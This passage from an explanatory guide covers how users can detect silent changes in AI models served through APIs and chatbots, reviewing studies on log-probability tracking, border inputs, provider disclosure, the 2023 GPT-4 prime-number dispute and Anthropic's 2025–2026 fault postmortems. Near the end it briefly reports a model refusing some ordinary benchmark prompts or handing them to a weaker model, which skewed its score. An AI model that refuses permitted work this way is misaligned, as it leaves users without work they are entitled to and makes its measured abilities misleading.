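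The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. She does this ten times on one occasion and ten times on another. Each reply comes with a list of tokens and their log probabilities. If a token is missing from one list, she gives it the lowest value on that list, because its true value can't be higher. She then averages each token's log probability over the ten replies from each occasion. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

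S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|

Here n is the number of different tokens on the lists. With three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| B | −1.40 | −1.25 | 0.15 |
| C | −3.00 | −3.30 | 0.30 |

S is 0.19. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because of the numerical noise described earlier. To judge whether 0.19 is large, she needs a permutation test, as she did for the Brier score. The computer repeatedly splits the 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is at least 0.19.

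A meaningless one-letter prompt such as "x" is enough to detect a change in a model, because retraining or compressing one usually alters all its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This affects its output on almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better than "x".

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others. One compared earlier and later accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. The other, Gao and colleagues' model equality testing, collects several replies from both systems to each of about 25 prompts and checks whether replies from different systems match, token by token, less often than replies from the same system.

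The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them a little more, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The AUC in the table (the same measure as AUROC) here shows how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones. The cost is for sending the prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
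| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the table doesn't show that log-probability tracking is more accurate overall than the questions. But log-probability tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper and better at detecting small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas about 6% had to be removed for the questions to detect the change reliably, and half for model equality testing.

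The multiple-choice result is also encouraging for our user, who can compare the answers to her 100 questions one by one in the same way. However, the researchers asked each question ten times on each occasion.

### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. The researchers didn't know when an endpoint had really changed, so they set a high threshold for flagging a change. The difference between one day's replies and the next had to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. They still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints.

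Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original weights. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but a difference remains after allowing for that. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint observed for one year), while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. Three changes are too few for a precise comparison.

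The researchers asked four providers about some of the changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, so none of the 37 suspected changes has been confirmed. At least one was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests only a change in how the software converts tokens into text.

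### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

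The temperature formula shows why these prompts are useful. If two tokens' scores differ by g and all the others are far behind, the leading token's probability is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the model puts one of them ahead by 0.01 logits. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to only 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Near temperature 0, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even chance into a near certainty. A prompt on which one token already leads by two logits would be no use for detecting such a change, because that token would win almost every time both before and after it.

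The researchers find border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They send five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every later check. If the two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so unanimous replies to one border input are weak evidence that the system has changed. All five will produce unanimous replies by chance in about one check in a thousand.

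In tests on nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so a user who kept requesting the old name would have been testing an entirely different model.

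The researchers found border inputs on only about three quarters of 131 endpoints. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token the user sees is then not the first one the model wrote. It also needs a temperature close to 0, which Anthropic's API no longer accepts for newer models.

### What the detectors miss

| | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
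| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | Changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies shorter |
| Border inputs | A temperature near 0 and a visible first token | The same changes |
| Model equality testing | Several replies to each prompt from both systems | Small changes |
| Marked reference set | An answer key | Changes that don't affect the marks |

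Model equality testing has the advantage of examining longer replies than the two cheaper methods do. It can also compare a provider's replies with those of the published weights, to check whether the provider serves the model it advertises. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models and found that at 11 of 31 endpoints, replies were distributed differently from those of the published weights. But the test can miss real differences between models and report false ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's detection rate for compression of a small model was usually only about 5%, and that different serving software could make two copies of one model look different.

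None of these methods shows what caused a change. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe their monitoring service, which compares replies to fixed prompts every few hours. When the service raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm at nearly every check. The service took 18 checks to detect that the researchers had lowered a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

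In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compared how often they picked each one. The test sometimes raised an alarm when only the system prompt or another setting had changed. It can't distinguish a different model from the same model with an added search tool.

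A provider could also recognise the test, because ordinary users don't send "x" every hour. A dishonest provider could then route the test requests to the original model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by asking ordinary questions, each only once. However, their test needs a local copy of the model for comparison, so it works only for open-weight models.

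Our user can best use a cheap detector to decide when to run her 100 questions. If she ran the full set once a month and after every alarm, she would do far fewer significance tests than if she ran it every Monday, so she would have fewer false alarms to correct for. After an alarm, she should look at the results for tax, leaflets and letters separately. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports exploratory evidence that, after an update, targeted tests can reveal declines that don't show in overall scores.

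### What a model's name fixes

If our user requests a snapshot instead of an alias, she at least rules out announced version changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much nine companies that serve their own models disclose about changes after release. On its 29-question scorecard, the companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

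All nine companies offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, so someone who tested it every month would have recorded scores for different models as one series. Chatbot users have even less information, because none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

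Abraham and Bucknall also checked whether an outsider could link a reply to the version the company had evaluated. No company made this possible. In its safety report on GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without saying which snapshot produced them, whereas the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it had evaluated, but a user still has to take the company's word that her reply came from it.

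The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company changes its models more often. One person assigned all the scores, although a co-author audited the evidence behind them. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the missing link is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code.

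Even when a model snapshot is fixed, the rest of the system can change. OpenAI supplies a code called system_fingerprint to help customers detect changes behind a model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, including those of dated snapshots, referred to a stable enough configuration. The code can change while the weights stay the same, because a configuration also includes serving software and hardware. That may be why Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, although the two studies covered different periods and used very different thresholds.

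### A month of chatbot judgments

The methods above work through an API, whereas *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) studied what an ordinary chatbot user would see. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. The configurations were Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, and Mistral's chatbot. Each run used a new temporary chat.

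Vasilyev defined the drift over d days as the average absolute difference between scores that one chatbot gave to the same item d days apart:

drift(d) = average of |v(t + d, i) − v(t, j)|

Here v is the score, t is the day, and i and j are the runs on each day. When d = 0, the formula compares the two runs on the same day, which gives the ordinary noise. For scores of presidential actions, this noise was 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini configurations and 0.55 for Mistral's.

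Scores one day apart differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this jump mostly to the order of the items, which he shuffled every day but kept the same for both runs on a given day. One more day of news was unlikely to change how actions taken months or years earlier looked. As the gap widened from one day to 25 days, drift rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral's.

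Mistral's drift rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mainly because the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service on 27 September. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions then fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments became about three times as long. Little changed in the interface except that one option was renamed and, a day later, one was missing.

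The drift curve makes this sudden change look gradual. Among pairs of days one day apart, only one in 29 spans the change. At ten days apart, half the pairs do, and from sixteen days onwards all of them do. The average difference therefore rises steadily even though the system changed only once. Our user should plot her scores by date, so that a sudden change appears as a jump.

Vasilyev found two other changes. On six days, Sonnet 5's stated training cutoff was August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16% longer. On five days in September, both Opus 5 configurations gave far more neutral scores than usual, and he doesn't know why. He picked out the unusual Opus days by looking at the data, which makes them seem more unusual than they are. However, the scores from all the days before Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September also differed significantly from the scores from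 that day on.

The judgments changed, but the questions have no answer key, so these results don't show whether the judgments became better or worse. After its change, Mistral's chatbot agreed more closely with the other chatbots about presidential actions, but all of them could share the same errors.

### What to fix and record in each run

Our user can't control a provider's hardware or traffic, but she can fix much of the rest and record what she can't fix.

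| | What to fix | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A snapshot, if the service offers one | The name she requested, and any model name or system_fingerprint that comes back |
| System prompt | The same text every time | The full text, or the name and version of the app if the prompt is hidden |
| Reasoning effort and other settings | An explicit value, not the default | Every setting, including temperature and the cap on length |
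| Tools | On or off, as in her normal use | Which tools were available and which the system used |
| Memory | Off for the main series | Whether it was on, and what it contained |
| Session | A new one for each question | Whether it was new or continued, and the order of the questions |
| Date | The same day and time each week | The date, time and time zone |
| Replies | – | The complete text, stated confidence and any error messages |

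If web search is on, a better answer may come from a new web page rather than a new model. But if she normally uses search, turning it off means testing a system she doesn't use. She could keep search on for the main series and save the pages it finds, to check whether a changed answer came from a changed source.

The tester should record whether each session was new, because earlier answers can affect later ones and the length of the session may also matter. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes the loss of quality in very long prompts as a form of drift, although it doesn't measure the effect. If 100 questions are asked in a single session, the score could therefore fall because an earlier answer was longer than usual.

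If a chatbot doesn't show which snapshot it is using, she can also ask it each week when its training data end. The answer doesn't reliably identify the model, but a change in it would be a reason to look more closely, as it was for Vasilyev.

### The same weights with memory switched on

Many chatbots can save notes or passages from past conversations and add some of them to the text the model receives in a new one. If our user switches on this memory feature in April and the provider hasn't changed the model, whether she is still testing the same system depends on what she wants to know.

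If she wants to know whether the provider has changed the model, the system is the same, because the weights are the same. A difference between March without memory and April with memory would not be evidence that the provider had changed it. If she wants to know how far to trust the answers she now gets, the system is different. Ristea and Mavroudis support this distinction by defining a configuration to include anything that may materially affect the evaluated behaviour, including prompts and retrieved text. Memory adds text to the prompt, so it is part of the configuration too. Ristea and Mavroudis also treat a name as stable only relative to a particular context of use. The results of an evaluation without memory therefore can't simply be applied to a chatbot with it.

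Memory can raise or lower her score. A saved note that she is self-employed may help the chatbot answer a question about allowances, but if she has since taken a salaried job, the same note may lead to a wrong answer. If she corrected the chatbot's filing deadline in February, it may use the saved correction to give the right date in March, and her score will rise although the model itself has not improved. Starting a new session for each question may not keep the answers separate either, because an early answer can influence later ones through the saved notes. The 100 marks are then no longer independent, and the coin-toss test requires them to be.

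She can separate the two questions by running the set twice on the same day, once with memory off and once with it on. Suppose she gets these scores:

| | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 84 | 84 |
| Memory on | 86 | 79 |

If the fall from 86 to 79 consists of nine losses and two gains, its p-value is 0.03, or somewhat higher if memory has made the answers depend on one another. There is no sign in the scores without memory that the model has become worse, so she should read the saved notes before blaming the provider. Deleting an outdated note may solve the problem, but switching to another model snapshot probably wouldn't.

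The run with memory on can itself change the memory, so she should do it last, save a copy of the notes beforehand, and afterwards delete the test sessions and any notes they produced. She should also never tell the chatbot which answers were wrong. If the product doesn't let her see or delete its notes, she can't keep its memory constant between runs. Her scores will still measure how well the chatbot did on each date, but she won't be able to tell whether a change in them came from the model or from what the chatbot has saved about her.

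## What a changed or unchanged score does and does not show

Even if our user keeps the settings, the memory and the 100 questions the same, her score can fall by more than chance would explain without the system having lost an ability. She will probably conclude that it has lost one, a mistake illustrated by a dispute about GPT-4 in 2023. Her score can also stay level while the answers get worse, and she may then decide that she is imagining the decline. Two sets of faults at Anthropic illustrate this second mistake.

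### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions, which OpenAI offered under separate dated names. For one task, they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, telling it each time to think step by step before answering yes or no.

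The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right, and the June version got 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four, so the June version was mostly answering "no" without writing out any steps.

A fall of 95 points on 500 questions can't be luck. However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a system that can't tell prime from composite (not prime) numbers would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite".

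### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the test had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive for developers to repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, is much cheaper, and can bring out or suppress a capability. Developers fine-tune regularly, so one would expect behaviour to vary between versions while capability stays about the same.

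To test their explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, from composite to prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that "all four models are equally awful" at the task. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor suggests that fine-tuning after March may have included fewer primes, which would have shifted GPT-4's default answer from prime to composite. This is a guess, since OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed.

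Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and tested with 500 primes and 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

The June result fits the reply, because the June version answered "composite" almost every time, and a system that ignores the number will average 50% on a balanced set whatever its mix of answers. The March result doesn't fit, because a system that almost always said "prime" could not have reached 840 correct answers. Even if the March version got all 500 primes right, it must also have got at least 340 of the 500 composites right.

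### Why the two sets of composites disagree

The two sets of composites differ greatly in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't find the answer by a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. Only about 900 of the roughly 16,900 composites between 1,000 and 20,000 qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on the hardest 5% or so, whereas random selection yields mostly easy numbers.

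The last digit alone is surprisingly informative. About 56% of the composites in this range are even, and another 11% end in 5. Consider a system that calls every such number composite and every other number prime:

| | 500 primes | 500 random composites | 500 composites with no factor below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
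| Looks only at the last digit | 100% | about 67% | 0% |

On the balanced set, the last-digit system would average 83.7%, almost the same as the March version's score. On Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, it would call every number prime, which is nearly what they observed. So both results could be correct. The March version may have classified easy composites correctly and answered "prime" by default for the rest, and the June version may have stopped making even the easy check.

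The near match in the scores doesn't prove that the March version worked this way. Chen and colleagues looked at eight of its replies and considered the reasoning mostly sound. But in one reply they published, the model wrote that dividing 4,323 by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder" and dividing it by 11 gives 393 with a remainder, and concluded that 4,323 was prime. Both divisions are actually exact. The researchers released the replies, so anyone could check how often the March version was right about odd composites that don't end in 5. If it was usually right about those, the last-digit explanation would be wrong.

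The results of a second mathematics test in the revised paper are harder to explain by shortcuts. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 is happy because it leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Without step-by-step prompt | With step-by-step prompt |
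|---|---|---|
| March version | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June version | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version usually answered that there was one happy number, which was evidently right about a third of the time. Any other fixed answer could have been right at most two-thirds of the time, so the March version could not have scored 83.6% by always giving the same answer. It must have done some real calculation when it wrote out its steps.

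The claim that all the versions were equally bad therefore holds for hard prime numbers but not for this task. However, the happy-number test doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability to count happy numbers. It may still have been able to count them when it wrote out its steps, but no longer wrote them out in response to this prompt. To find out, the researchers would have needed to try other prompts that made it write out its steps. A restored score would have shown that the ability was still there, but if the score stayed low, the ability might have been lost or the researchers might not have found the right prompt.

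Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction between a change in behavior and a loss of capability is little comfort to users whose established prompts stop working. But it affects what those users should do next. If the model can still do the task, a new prompt may solve the problem. Otherwise, they need a different model or the older snapshot.

### When the grader marks the format

The same paper contains a clearer example of a score that fell although the answers did not get worse. Chen and colleagues gave both versions 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and asked for only the code. They sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's.

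The June version began putting its code between marks that tell a chat program to display it as code. A person would hardly notice them, but the judge could not run a reply that contained them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be helpful. They also wrote that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code was correct. This was mistaken, because the judge accepted only code that passed its tests. However, the judge gave a single result that combined formatting and correctness.

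When the researchers removed the extra text and submitted the code again, the result reversed:

| Accepted by LeetCode | As returned | Extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 lost 42 points by the first measure and gained 18 by the second. The gain is uncertain because 18 points is only nine problems out of 50. The first measure doesn't test programming skill, but it matters to a company that feeds replies straight into other software, because that software would have stopped working in June.

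Formatting can also produce a false improvement. In another test, the models had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia through a program that required replies in a fixed format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the paper's example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read its reply and returned an error.

### How a score can hide a change

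A balanced test can hide a change in a system's answers. Suppose a test has 500 primes and 500 composites, and a system answers "prime" to everything in March and "composite" to everything in June. It scores 50% both times, although every answer has changed. McNemar's test would not detect the change either, because the 500 answers that became wrong cancel the 500 that became right. The change shows only if the evaluator reports accuracy on primes and composites separately.

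Real changes in a model's answers can also partly cancel out in its score, so a small change in accuracy shows little about how individual answers changed. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

The Anthropic faults hid from the scores in a different way, because they affected only some requests or some kinds of session.

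Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude, which overlapped in August and September of that year.

| Began | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs | From September 4 |
| August 25 | A wrong setting on one type of chip made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English reply | September 2 |
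| August 25 or 26 (the report gives both) | New code for choosing tokens exposed an older fault, which sometimes removed the most probable token | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, the company made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share increased. In the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%.

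### How little a rare fault moves the average

If a fault affects a share s of requests, and accuracy is normally a but only a_f on the affected requests, then

fall in average accuracy = s × (a − a_f)

The difference in brackets can't exceed 1, so the average can't fall by more than s. A fault in 0.8% of requests can lower accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and only if the system would otherwise have answered every question correctly and now gets every affected question wrong. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the affected answers were. Suppose accuracy on them fell from 84% to 60%. The last column uses the earlier formula for the number of items that a paired test needs, with a 10% flip rate and 80% power:

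| Share of requests affected | Largest possible fall | Fall from 84% to 60% on affected requests lowers the average by | Items needed to detect that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.8 points | 0.19 points | about 168,000 |
| 16% | 16 points | 3.8 points | about 420 |

Our user could not detect the first fault from her total score, because on average fewer than one of her 100 questions would go to the wrong server. Even in the worst hour, she would have needed about 400 questions to detect it.

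The harm to some users was much greater than the average. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-up messages. If 0.8% of the messages in 1,000 sessions of 30 messages each went to a wrong server, 240 messages would be affected. If the software chose a server independently for each message, about 214 sessions would contain at least one bad reply, usually just one. If it chose a server once per session and kept it, eight sessions would be bad from beginning to end, and the other 992 would be normal. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second case eight users would rightly say that the system had become much worse.

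Anthropic reports that roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code in those weeks had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This could happen even if only a small share of requests were misrouted. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance that at least one was. The company doesn't say how many users had whole sessions affected.

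### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations in 2025 did not detect the decline users were reporting, and gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a task may not change the final score. The company also relied too much on noisy evaluations. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. The third fault also depended on which operations had run just before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

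Anthropic ran regular evaluations on its systems but did not run them continuously on the production system that serves customers. A test on a separate copy can't detect a routing fault if the copy doesn't use the same router. An outside tester's chance of detecting the fault also depended on which service they used. Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers on Anthropic's own service, but the share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester who reached the model through Google could have run thousands of questions without encountering the fault.

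According to Anthropic's report of April 23, 2026, the three changes to Claude Code early that year reached users for other reasons. Internal tests had detected the effect of one change, a lower default reasoning effort, which gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company considered this a good tradeoff until customers complained, and it restored the old default on April 7.

The bug that discarded earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour passed human and automated code reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. A test that starts a new session for each question can't detect such a bug, however many questions it contains. In the formula above, s is zero for the test even if it is large for people who return to a session after more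 than an hour.

The new line in the system prompt was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the new line on April 20.

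A 3% drop on one evaluation out of several is modest evidence of a real decline, though chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models. The company hasn't published the number of tasks, so outsiders can't calculate a p-value. The earlier finding of no drop was valid, but only for the tasks in those evaluations. A length limit may considerably harm performance on tasks that need longer answers without affecting those where a short answer is enough.

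Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?* quotes an Anthropic account as saying that "the models themselves didn't regress". That statement and the customers' complaints can both be true, because the company was referring to the models and the customers were describing the product they used.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The two cases suggest five additions to the weekly run. None requires access to the provider's systems.

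| Check | What our user does | What she may find |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced items | Includes about as many questions with the answer "no" as with "yes", and scores them separately | A changed default answer |
| Several prompts | Asks the failed questions again in two or three other wordings | An ability that her usual wording no longer brings out |
| Separate marks for format and substance | Records whether the answer was right and whether it came in the form she asked for | A right answer that the grader rejected |
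| The production system | Asks through the app and account she uses every day | A fault in the product or its servers |
| Results by session or user | Saves a session number with every mark | A fault that ruins a few sessions |

The first check also matters for question sets that aren't about prime numbers. Suppose 20 of her 100 questions ask whether she may deduct a certain expense, and the correct answer is yes for 18 of them because she wrote down the deductions she knew about. If the old version answered yes to all 20 and a more cautious new version answers no to all 20, her score falls by 16 points. If ten of the correct answers were yes and ten were no, the same change would leave her total score unchanged, but the score on the yes questions would fall from 10 to 0 and the score on the no questions would rise from 0 to 10.

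An evaluator who tries other wordings should choose them before seeing the results, and should also test them on some questions the system still answers correctly. If she retries only the failures, a few will turn into right answers by luck, and she may mistake this for a hidden ability. Ideally she would also try the new wordings on the older snapshot, because they might have improved its answers just as much.

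Results by session can reveal a fault that barely changes the total. Suppose she asks her questions in 20 sessions of five, and the system gets all five wrong in one of them. If its accuracy is 84%, the questions are equally hard and the answers are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 for a given session and about 1 in 500 for at least one of the 20. Yet her total would drop only from about 84 to 80, which is not significant on 100 questions. Answers within a session aren't fully independent, though, so she should ask the same five questions in another new session before she blames the server. If the system then answers them correctly, the questions themselves were not the problem.

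This arrangement conflicts with the earlier advice to start a new session for every question, so she can keep the main series as it is and run a small second series in longer sessions. To test for something like the 2026 bug, she could begin a task with several steps, leave the session alone for 70 minutes, and then continue for a few more turns. In those turns, she could ask a question that depends on why the system made an earlier choice, such as why it ruled out one of two ways of treating an expense. Asking it to repeat a fact from the beginning wouldn't be enough, because that bug removed the model's reasoning but left the visible conversation in place.

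Two simpler mistakes can make all these checks useless. One is to compare scores on different questions. In April 2026, the makers of BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score on their test of invented facts had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, and that the score on the six shared tasks had barely changed. If so, the model must have averaged only about 65% on the 24 new tasks, which were probably harder. Claude Code was worse at the time because of the faults just described, but this comparison was not evidence of that.

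The other mistake is to attribute a score to a model that didn't produce all the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and that the rate of such fallbacks reached 100% on one programming test. The score from that test doesn't measure Fable 5's programming ability, though it may still reflect what a customer would have received. Testers should count refusals and redirected questions separately from wrong answers.

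### What complaints add

Users noticed both sets of faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. They use the product in far more ways than any test covers, including long sessions, idle sessions and unusual languages. In 2026, the company thanked users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had enabled it to find and fix the problems.

Users' explanations were less reliable than their observations. Some suspected that the company was saving money or computing power. A week before its own report, Anthropic told Axios that it had changed the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Outsiders can't verify a company's motives, and testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal them.

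Complaints alone are weak evidence that a model has got worse, because people's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024, and both models in each comparison were fixed versions. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

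In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the beginning. That share should have changed if one model in a pair had deteriorated or if voters had become careless. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Visitors may also have begun to ask harder questions, but harshness still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts.

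The voting records contain no text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical questions. They identified voters by network address, which several people may share. The typical pair was on the site for only about two months, so the long trend is many shorter ones joined together. Still, it would be hard to explain the whole rise by hidden faults in the models, since the researchers found it in 17 of the 18 models they examined individually. When they estimated the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise per model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

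A provider that counts complaints will therefore see them increase even if it changes nothing, which makes an increase weaker evidence of a real fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real fault occurs in ten months out of 100, and complaints surge in nine of those ten months but also in 45 of the other 90. Only one in six surges would then coincide with a real fault. Now suppose that in six of the ten faulty months, and in two of the other 90, users post an example that others can reproduce. Three out of four months with such an example would have a real fault.

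The timing of complaints can also help. The standards of voters on Chatbot Arena rose by a point or two a month, whereas complaints about Claude rose sharply on August 29, 2025, the day the company changed how it spread traffic. A sudden increase is harder to attribute to rising expectations, although a widely shared post can cause one by prompting people to look for faults.

Even a large collection of records needs careful interpretation. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of 2026. Anthropic replied that it had made the reasoning less visible in the product, which did not affect how the model worked, and that it had also changed the default effort. An analyst who measures only visible reasoning can't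 separate these two changes and would also need to compare the quality of the finished work.

If our user has saved the old letters, she can find out whether her standards have changed. She can mix ten letters from March with ten new ones written from the same requests, hide the dates, and ask someone else to shuffle them before she rates each one. If she now rates the March letters lower than she did in March, her standards have probably risen. If she rates the new letters lower than the old ones, the letters have probably become worse, even if the score on the 100 questions hasn't changed.

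## Whether results on known answers carry over to unknown ones

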